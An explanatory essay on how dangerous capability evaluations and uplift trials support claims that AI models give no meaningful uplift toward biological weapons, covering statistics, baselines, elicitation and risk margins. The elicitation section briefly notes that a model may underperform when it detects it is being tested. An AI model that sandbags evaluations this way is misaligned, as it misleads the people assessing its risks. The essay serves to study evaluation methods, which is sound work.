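# How dangerous capability evaluations justify declaring no meaningful uplift

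## What a finding of no meaningful uplift claims

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would put the public at serious risk, or help a person do it. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model, sometimes with outside groups, and publish the results in a document called a system card. The main worry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, adds advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour by the model. Biology gets much of the attention because, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and the equipment and materials for biological work have become cheaper and easier to get.

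The easiest way for evaluators to gather evidence is to have the model answer exam-style questions alone. Specialists may also spend time probing the model and then rate how much it helped them. An uplift trial takes the most work. Researchers give some people the model, withhold it from a control group, and compare how the two groups do on the same task. A company may use any of these kinds of evidence to announce that its model gives no meaningful uplift, that the uplift is limited, or that the model stays below a threshold. These announcements sound similar but can rest on very different findings, some much weaker than a reader would guess.

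### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. The comparison matters because a correct answer from a model is not dangerous in itself if the same answer is in every textbook. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. The baseline is what the control group can use and how well it performs. Anthropic uses the internet as the baseline in its own trials because it considers this the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

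The usual measure is the uplift ratio, which is the success rate or score with the model divided by the success rate or score without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means people do twice as well with the model. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the calculation divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as an infinite ratio and a warning sign, because the model has enabled people to do something they could not do before.

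Organisations don't all use "uplift" in this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists some of the disagreements. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI safety institute ties uplift studies to real-world harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human performance in the comparison. A reader who sees "no uplift" in a company document has to find out which meaning the company intended.

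"Meaningful" is even vaguer. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale", and acknowledged that its estimates of that harm were highly uncertain. This wording ties "meaningful" to consequences but doesn't specify whether a ratio of 1.5, 3 or 10 would qualify.

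### An invented trial

Suppose a company recruits 100 science graduates and sets them a written planning exercise, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Fifty, picked at random, may use the model and the internet, while the other fifty have only the internet. Graders pass 14 people with the model (28%) and 10 without it (20%), so the uplift ratio is 1.4.

Four extra passes could easily be luck. The p-value puts a number on how easily: it is the chance of a gap at least this wide if the model in truth made no difference. Here it is about 0.35. Researchers by convention call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this company would report no significant difference. (The word has a technical meaning here and is no guide to size or importance. Companies also use it in the everyday sense, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it wrote that its Fable 5 model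 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else".)

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value for judging safety, because it gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For a ratio, statisticians work it out on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance would typically push it, is

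√(1/14 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50) ≈ 0.363.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.374 to 1.047. Converted back into ratios, the interval is 0.69 to 2.85. So the trial is compatible with a model that lowers people's chance of success, leaves it unchanged, or nearly triples it.

The interval is this wide because the trial is small. Its size also limits its power, the chance that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. If the model truly doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with fifty people in each group would have a power of about 59%, so about four in ten such trials would show no significant difference. If the true ratio were 1.4, the power would be only about 15%.

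### Three statements that sound alike

A finding of "no significant difference" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the gap seen in that one study. Anthropic describes a 2023 experiment in which other researchers compared attack plans that people had drawn up with language models against plans drawn up with the internet alone, and found no statistically significant difference. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small pilot with basic laboratory tasks, in which some of the eight participants could use a version of Claude and the rest had only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, and Anthropic wrote that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way, which is the right reading of a study with eight participants.

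In later trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group and had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the difference from 2023 to better models. That probably explains most of it, but a null result alone can't show whether a model gave no help or the study was too small to detect the help.

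When a company says a result fell below a threshold, it is judging that the model has not reached the level of dangerous capability at which the company would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

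A model can be well short of CB-2 and still give a lot of uplift. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said that without its safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is a clearer example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Fifteen eight-hour days is 120 hours, more than seven times what the teams had. Graders' estimates are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, and speed is only one kind of uplift. Still, the result can't be described as "no difference", and Anthropic judged, reasonably by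 its own definition, that the model had not reached CB-2.

The meaning of "below the threshold" also depends on which threshold a company means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221. These results bear on the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model may well cross it, so "below the threshold" was true of this model only for CB-2.

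"The model is no worse than what already exists" is a comparison between models, and it need not involve any people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June, is an example. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no uplift trial and no expert probing. It found the model broadly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 and concluded that, "as with that model", Sonnet 5's uplift was limited. That conclusion depends on how good the evidence about Opus 4.8 was. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, drew a more modest comparison in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability. It also found that OpenAI's new model "remained highly capable", so the absence of a step change does not show that the model is harmless.

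The invented trial could support all three statements at once. The difference between its groups is not significant (p = 0.35). If the company had set its threshold at a 50% success rate, the trial's 28% would fall below it. And if 14 of 50 people had also passed with last year's model, the new one would look no worse. A model that more than doubles people's chance of success could still produce all of these results.

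### The complete claim

A claim that uplift is too small to matter needs more parts than any of those statements has:

> For these people, on this task, compared with this baseline, the uplift and its uncertainty lie below this margin.

The margin is the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. The company has to set it before knowing the result, because otherwise it could nearly always find a margin that the result satisfies. If the company in the example had chosen a ratio of 2, meaning a doubling, it could not make the claim, because the interval reaches 2.85. The same data would support the claim with a margin of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues offer as an example.

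If the trial were ten times larger and the success rates stayed the same, there would be 140 passes out of 500 against 100 out of 500. The ratio would still be 1.4, but the interval would narrow to between 1.12 and 1.75 and the p-value would drop to about 0.003. The model would almost certainly help, but by less than a doubling. A company with a margin of 2 could then say that the uplift was too small to matter, with better grounds than after the small trial that found no significant difference. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies inside a margin fixed in advance.

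The other parts of the claim limit how far it extends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify the population, task, setting and AI system for which each study's finding should hold, and treat the finding as evidence about that configuration only. A study of science graduates writing plans therefore does not establish whether the AI system would give meaningful uplift to virologists, or to anyone doing laboratory work.

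Published findings often leave out part of the claim, such as which weapons it covers. In the executive summary of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic calls the uplift "limited" for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. The fuller passage later in the card comes under CB-2 and concerns new weapons, though a reader of the summary would naturally think the finding also covered a novice making a known one. On known weapons, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure and applies the protections it uses for models it treats as having reached CB-1. Findings can also omit the margin. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have changed the decision.

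### What companies claim now

Until 2025, a finding of no meaningful uplift was a finding about novices, and the leading companies said their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. That position changed within a few months. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. In June, OpenAI warned that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" risk level in its safety policy, and described the danger as "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025). A month later, OpenAI applied that level to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies now justify release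 mainly by pointing to their safeguards.

The newest system cards continue in this direction. OpenAI rates both of the models it launched on 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capability (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Several of the newer biology tests involve tasks that researchers do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one on predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support, another on inventing methods in computational biology, and a third on carrying out a simulated laboratory workflow. At Anthropic the open question is likewise CB-2, and it has become harder to answer. The company called its June decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those for previous models.

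So when a leading company says today that a model adds little, it usually means little help to experts, or it is describing a smaller model that trails its own best one. Even for the smaller models, companies no longer rule out meaningful help to novices, as Sonnet 5 shows. The older question of whether a model helps novices matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot enforce its filters on a copy running on someone else's computer, so its case for release has to rest on how little the model adds to what people can already do or download.

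## Choosing the participants, the comparison and the task

The uplift a trial measures depends on whom researchers recruit, what the control group may use, what task participants do, and how hard the researchers work to get good answers out of the model. Any of these choices can make a large uplift look small or a small one look large before the statistical analysis begins.

### Novices or experts

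The participants are usually novices, partly because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they had the means. A country of 100 million people would then contain about 100 such people, while a profession of 100,000 biologists would contain an average of 0.1. On these assumptions, a model that can help anyone is much more worrying than one that can help only professionals.

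The argument for testing experts is that it would warn a company earlier than testing novices. Someone who already knows the field asks better questions, notices wrong answers and may lack only one or two pieces of a dangerous project. A model could supply those pieces long before it could help a beginner complete the whole project. Past attacks give this argument some support. Trained scientists worked on the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

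The headcount argument also gets weaker when chances of success are taken into account. With the numbers above, the novices are the larger threat only if an expert's chance of success is less than a thousand times a novice's. A gap of that size is quite possible when the novice's chance is close to zero. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has a threshold for novices and another, added in March 2025, for help to state weapons programmes. The second is defined as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed team. A trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence about whether a model meets that second threshold.

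Even participants described as novices can have very different educational backgrounds. In the 153-person laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), nearly nine in ten participants had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about six in ten had at least a year of college but no degree. Other researchers have used graduates in English and film.

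Experts are harder to study than beginners because their skill can vary more and few of them will give up days of their time. Chance differences between small groups can then hide the model's effect. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a matched task without it. Half start with the model and half without, and researchers compare each person's two results. This works only if the two tasks are equally hard and people don't carry lessons from one to the other. Companies did run some expert trials in 2025 and 2026, mostly on written work.

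The participants' starting level also limits what a trial can show. If 80% of experts pass a task without the model, the uplift ratio cannot exceed 1.25 even if the model makes everyone pass. A task may also be so hard that novices score zero with or without the model, but the model might still help somebody slightly more skilled.

None of these groups includes the people the company is worried about, because researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials, who described this as a basic limit on misuse research. Students and professionals stand in for attackers, but they have different motives and much less at stake.

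### Which world to compare with

The control group's tools matter as much as its members. For its novice threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy compared full access to the model with "2023-level online resources", for attackers with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses an earlier baseline, the tools available in 2021. Today's models were not available at either date, so these comparisons measure what AI as a whole has added.

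Nobody can give a control group the internet of 2023, because people have since added a lot of model-written text to the web and search engines have begun to answer questions with AI. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and said the date was a way of clarifying what the threshold means. Researchers can let the control group use today's internet and forbid AI tools, which is close to the 2023 internet but not the same.

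A company could instead let the control group use last year's model. To see how this affects the result, suppose 300 science graduates attempt the same written task in three groups of 100.

| What the group may use | Passes out of 100 | New model's uplift ratio against this group |
|---|---:|---:|
| The internet without AI | 10 | 3.0 |
| The internet and last year's model | 28 | 1.07 |
| The internet and the new model | 30 | – |

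The new model triples the pass rate in the upper row and barely changes it in the lower one. Both calculations are correct. The upper row shows how much AI has added to what people could do with the internet alone, and the lower row shows how much this release would add if everyone already had last year's model.

Using last year's model as the baseline is fair when anyone can download it, because attackers then have it too. But companies often test models with the safeguards off. If last year's model is available only behind filters that work, the 28 passes reflect help that attackers never had, and counting that help in the baseline hides a danger that the filters were preventing.

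Moving the baseline forward each year can also conceal a large change in what people are able to do, because each step from one reference point to the next is small. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline year avoids the problem but becomes less relevant to the current decision over time, because almost any new model will look dangerous compared with the internet of 2023. A careful evaluator would report both comparisons and treat the use of older models to justify a release as a separate argument.

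Participants may not stick to the tools they are assigned, which pushes the result towards "no uplift". Keeping an experimental drug away from a control group is fairly easy, but anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab. In the example, the true pass rates are 10% without AI and 30% with the new model. If a quarter of the control group secretly use the model, that group's pass rate rises to 15% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%), and the uplift ratio falls from 3 to 2. If a fifth of the model group also barely use it, their pass rate drops to 26% and the ratio to 1.7.

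Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, logs of what participants used, and an amnesty after the trial for those who admit to breaking the rules. Paying a bonus for success would make participants more like determined attackers, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

### Written answers and laboratory work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the task. (*In silico* means on a computer.) The researchers, many at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants, mostly without scientific training, worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly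 assigned each of them to work with or without AI, typically on a single long task.

The AI group could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude. These models date from early and mid-2025 and are far weaker than current ones. The control group could use the ordinary internet but had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

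| Task set | Content | Time limit | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 0.277 with AI, 0.051 without; experts 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 1.5 hours | 0.413 with AI, 0.104 without; experts 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques and calculations | 1.5 hours | 0.253 with AI; experts 0.325 |
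| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading papers and figures | 1.5 hours | 0.422 with AI; models alone 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 0.278 with AI; best model alone 0.211 |
| World Class Biology | Research problems in several parts | 6 hours | Higher with AI |
| ABC-Bench | Three biology tasks that require coding | 5 hours | On one task, 0.778 with AI, 0.167 without |
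| Long-Form Virology | A six-part design problem | 13 hours | 0.534 with AI, 0.582 without |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and is larger here than the uplift ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the uplift ratio was roughly 3.5. The effect is large by either measure, and the whole interval lies well above 1. The trial's weakness is its small number of participants. Ten people answered the written questions, often with only two attempting each one, so although the trial covers many kinds of question, it includes few kinds of novice.

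Results vary widely between task sets. The uplift ratio was about 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, 4.0 on the pathogen test and 0.9 on Long-Form Virology. A company that had run only Long-Form Virology, the longest of the three and apparently the most realistic, could have reported that AI gave novices no uplift.

The researchers have a plausible explanation for that null result. They gave all the participants the scientific paper on which the problem was based. Models are good at finding the right paper, but the participants no longer needed that help and only had to read and interpret the paper. The models were not given the paper and had to search for suitable literature themselves. On one of the ABC-Bench tasks, both groups scored zero, so that task could not have shown any uplift either.

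Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the experts, who had no AI, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes for similar questions. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the novices without AI had just as long and did badly. Still, the difference in time means the trial does not show that novices with AI are better at virology than virologists, even on written questions.

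Strong results on written tasks don't guarantee strong results in the laboratory. A model can explain a technique, but a novice still has to carry it out with steady hands, notice when something looks wrong and wait, sometimes for days, to learn whether it worked. Several steps have to succeed in a row, and a mistake in one can undo the rest. A novice will also find it hard to recognise when a confident answer from the model is wrong.

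Suppose 5% of novices can produce a sound plan with the internet and 17% can with a model, and one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. The overall success rates are then 0.5% and 1.7%. The uplift ratio is still 3.4, but a trial with 50 people in each group would average 0.25 successes without the model and 0.85 with it. In about a third of such trials, nobody in either group would succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports very low completion rates in both groups and no significant difference between them. That result fits this pattern, but it also fits a model that helps little with lab work.

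On a hard task, participants with the model may get further than those without it and still fail. Scoring each step as well as the finished product can reveal this difference, and some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended it. But a trial has to pick one route to the goal out of many, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

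### Getting the best out of the model

On most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, the best model alone did better than the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253. For the multiple-choice sets, the researchers gave the model each question with no worked examples or expert coaching. The novices had several models and up to an hour and a half, and some had written prompts professionally. Many would have scored higher by copying the best model's answer.

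It is less clear why the novices didn't. Most of them tried to check what the models produced, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. The researchers suspect that people relied on the models too little. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat even the best model alone, so human effort evidently adds something on some tasks. But across most of the trial, the measured uplift was lower than what someone who used the models well could have gained.

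Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing time. The most obvious choice is whether to leave the safeguards on. If the model refuses to help, the participant has only the internet, and the AI group becomes a second control group. A trial with the safeguards on is a reasonable way to find out how well they protect the public today. It can't show that the underlying model lacks the ability to help, which matters because someone may later bypass the safeguards or steal the model.

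This is why Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to testing model versions without safety training. The policy also calls for testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from expert prompting, further training, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. A company that tests a model only through its chat window may miss much of what the model can do.

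Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards. This figure comes mainly from an analysis of participants' comments, so it shows that few complained, but the models may still have refused some requests. When the researchers tested models without human users on Long-Form Virology, two of the four refused most or all of the requests.

Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that people who had never used generative AI might show little uplift now, yet succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can select experienced people, train everyone, or balance skill levels between the two groups. These steps don't solve a deeper problem that another interviewee described. A trial measures how well people use a model at the time of the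 trial, but the company wants to know what will happen over the years after release, as users get better.

The time participants are given matters for a similar reason. On most of the task sets in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the AI group's scores kept improving as they worked while the control group's hardly changed, so a shorter trial would have found less uplift. Participants had at most thirteen hours, and Anthropic's planning trials allowed two days, but the attacker in Anthropic's 2025 threshold has up to a year.

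The model may change during the trial. One team studying cyberattacks told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests after an update that didn't change its name. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in their work, the comparison with the control group can still be valid, but the result describes a mixture of models. If early participants use one version and later participants another, it may not be valid to combine their results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The best protection is for the developer to guarantee access to a fixed version until the trial ends.

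Weak elicitation is a particular problem for a claim of no meaningful uplift, because it nearly always lowers the AI group's results towards the control group's. A larger sample won't correct the error. Suppose a model could raise the success rate from 10% to 30%, but poor prompting and too little time halve the gain, so that only 20% succeed. With 5,000 people in each group, the measured uplift ratio would be 2, with a 95% interval of 1.81 to 2.21. The interval is narrow but falls well short of the true ratio, 3. A model may also perform below its real ability when it detects signs that it is being tested, which would bias the result in the same direction.

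### How trials can overstate uplift

Critics of alarming results can fairly argue that trials also make dangerous work look too easy. Researchers supply a working laboratory, the right materials and a clear goal, and they often divide a long project into short tasks with known answers. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment, choose a workable plan without a grader and avoid getting caught. A model may not help much with some of these steps.

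Leaving steps out of the task can inflate the measured uplift, and by how much depends on whether the researchers report the difference between success rates or their ratio. Suppose a trial that leaves out getting the equipment finds success rates of 10% without the model and 30% with it. If only one attacker in ten in either group could get the equipment, the real rates would be 1% and 3%. The difference would fall from 20 percentage points to 2, but the ratio would still be 3. The ratio is too high when the researchers keep mainly the steps that models are good at, such as answering questions.

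Restrictions on the control group can inflate the ratio as well. If its members may not write to specialists or ask questions on a forum, they have fewer resources than an attacker without AI, and the study counts it as uplift when the model replaces the help that the researchers prohibited. Participants' expectations may inflate the ratio further. There is no convincing placebo for a model, so participants know whether they have one, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

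These errors matter most to someone who wants to prove that a model is dangerous. A company's case for "no meaningful uplift" is stronger if its participants do no better than the control group even with a ready-made laboratory, a simplified task and a model without safeguards. Choosing inexperienced users, a short time limit or a control group that already has last year's model does not strengthen the case.

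## Deciding how much uplift would matter

A trial can measure how much a model helps people, but how much help would be too much depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed without it, how much harm a success would do, and how much added risk the public should have to accept. A company that wants to call an uplift negligible has to estimate the first three, defend an answer to the fourth, and use them to set a margin before the trial begins. Differences below the margin make up the dead band, the range that the evaluator treats as negligible.

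### Deriving a margin

Suppose that ten people or small groups around the world try each year to start an epidemic on purpose. Without AI, each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, and a success kills 100,000 people on average. (All these numbers are invented.) Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

10 × 0.0001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year.

This is a long-run average. In nearly every year nobody dies, and about once in a thousand years an attack kills 100,000.

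Now suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 200 expected deaths a year. A model with an uplift ratio of U raises the expected deaths from 100 to 100 × U, so it adds 100 × (U − 1). That comes to 200 when U is 3. The general formula is

largest acceptable ratio = 1 + tolerable added deaths ÷ (attempts × chance of success without the model × deaths per success).

The limit can also be stated as an absolute difference, the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Here the largest acceptable difference is 200 ÷ (10 × 100,000) = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, which would raise attackers' chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%.

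The margin is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below the first changes one of them tenfold and leaves the rest alone.

| Input changed | Expected deaths a year without the model | Largest acceptable ratio | Largest acceptable rise in success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 3 | 0.02 points |
| Attempts: 10 to 100 a year | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.002 points |
| Success without the model: 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.02 points |
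| Deaths per success: 100,000 to 1 million | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.002 points |
| Tolerable added deaths: 200 to 2,000 a year | 100 | 21 | 0.2 points |

A margin of 1.2 would stop almost any useful model, and a margin of 21 would stop very few. The table also shows an advantage of using absolute differences instead of ratios. If attackers already succeed ten times as often as the evaluator thought, the acceptable ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, but the acceptable rise in the success rate stays at 0.02 points.

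The formula assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If attempts doubled from 10 to 20 because success became easier, the largest acceptable ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, since the extra attackers would use up much of the allowance.

Deciding how much added risk is tolerable means judging what the public should accept in return for the model's benefits, which no experiment can determine. A company that earns money from the model has an obvious interest in setting that level high.

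### An attempt with real estimates

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through a calculation of this kind for the research organisation GovAI. It covers a narrow scenario in which one person, or a group of up to five, makes a known virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of training, how many of them could do the laboratory work, how often practical obstacles or the police would stop them, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

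Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%, and that it also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The graduates' uplift ratio is 11, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the risk without AI comes from biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and Righetti assumes that AI only doubles their success rate. A ratio measured in one group therefore can't simply be applied to everybody. The sevenfold figure also includes a guess that easier success would lead twice as many graduates to try. This effect on attempts can matter more than the gain in laboratory skill. Raising the graduates'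 laboratory success to 10% and changing nothing else keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, but that number exceeds 100,000 if one graduate in a million also tries each year.

Estimates of the added harm are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it. For the experts alone, the medians were 5,000 and 7,000. So even the central estimates of the added harm range from 2,000 deaths a year to Righetti's 12,000, and a margin derived from them would vary just as much.

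Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But that definition describes how bad an outcome has to be, and every epidemic in the scenario is that bad with or without AI. A margin also requires a limit on how much more likely the model may make such an outcome, which the definition doesn't give.

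Even with a range this wide, the calculation is worth doing because it lets critics see which estimate they disagree with. A company that announces a margin without such a calculation is still making assumptions about attackers and deaths, but nobody outside the company can tell what they are.

### The Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 planning trial

Anthropic has published the most complete example of a margin for an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only by Anthropic.

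In May 2025, Anthropic reported a two-day planning trial of the Claude 4 models. The trial compared contractors who had only the internet with contractors who also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Those with Claude could use its extended reasoning and research tools but received no coaching. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

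| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic wrote that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk at an acceptable level, while a ratio of 5 or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. With a control score of 25%, scores up to 70% are acceptable, and both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fell within that range. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach its threshold for novices, but that Opus 4 was too close to rule out having reached it, and it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. That caution was sensible, since the averages came from very small groups and had published uncertainties of 11 to 13 points.

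Grading is another source of uncertainty. Anthropic had reported a ratio of about 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but gave it as 1.53 after Deloitte updated the rubric. That change is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 line.

### A threshold that no model could reach

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, would be a score of 125%. Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores, so they allowed that the threshold could make sense if scores could exceed 100%. But Anthropic reported the scores as percentages, and the best individual score it mentioned from the earlier trial was 91%, so the maximum was probably 100%.

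On that reading, the highest possible ratio was 4, so even a model that let every participant write a perfect plan would have fallen short of "significant additional risk".

The alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, is also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Ho and Berg suggest another reading, in which raw uplift is the gain divided by the assisted group's score. This equals 1 − 1/U, which is 0.8 when U is 5. The two thresholds would then be equivalent, and neither would be reachable.

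A third reading, that "raw uplift" was a loose label for the assisted group's average score, makes more practical sense. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 80% in that group would indicate the dangerous level of capability. On this reading, Opus 4 would have reached the threshold at 80%, a ratio of 3.2. Anthropic has not confirmed this reading, and the threshold needs a clearer definition, because readers can't tell whether the score it requires is possible.

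The ceiling affects the lower threshold too. A ratio of U is reachable only if the control group scores no more than 1/U, which is 20% for a ratio of 5 and about 36% for a ratio of 2.8. If an easier task or an unusually skilled control group had raised Anthropic's control average to 40%, the highest possible ratio would have been 2.5, and every model, however dangerous, would have landed in the acceptable range.

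Evaluators can check for this before the trial by running a small pilot without the model and multiplying the baseline score by the margin. If the result is close to or above 100%, they can make the task harder.

### Ratios and absolute differences

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare studies that measure accuracy, speed or quality. But equal ratios can describe very different amounts of danger, as these invented success rates show.

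| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Absolute difference | Extra successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.04 points | 4 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 400 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 80 points | 8,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points | 4,000 |

A model that raises attackers' success rate from 50% to 90% has the lowest ratio in the table, but it produces a thousand times as many extra successes as one that raises the rate from 0.01% to 0.05%. The ratio stays close to 1 when the baseline is high and becomes unstable when the baseline is low. If one person in 50 passes without the model and three in 50 pass with it, the ratio is 3, and a single extra pass in the control group would halve it.

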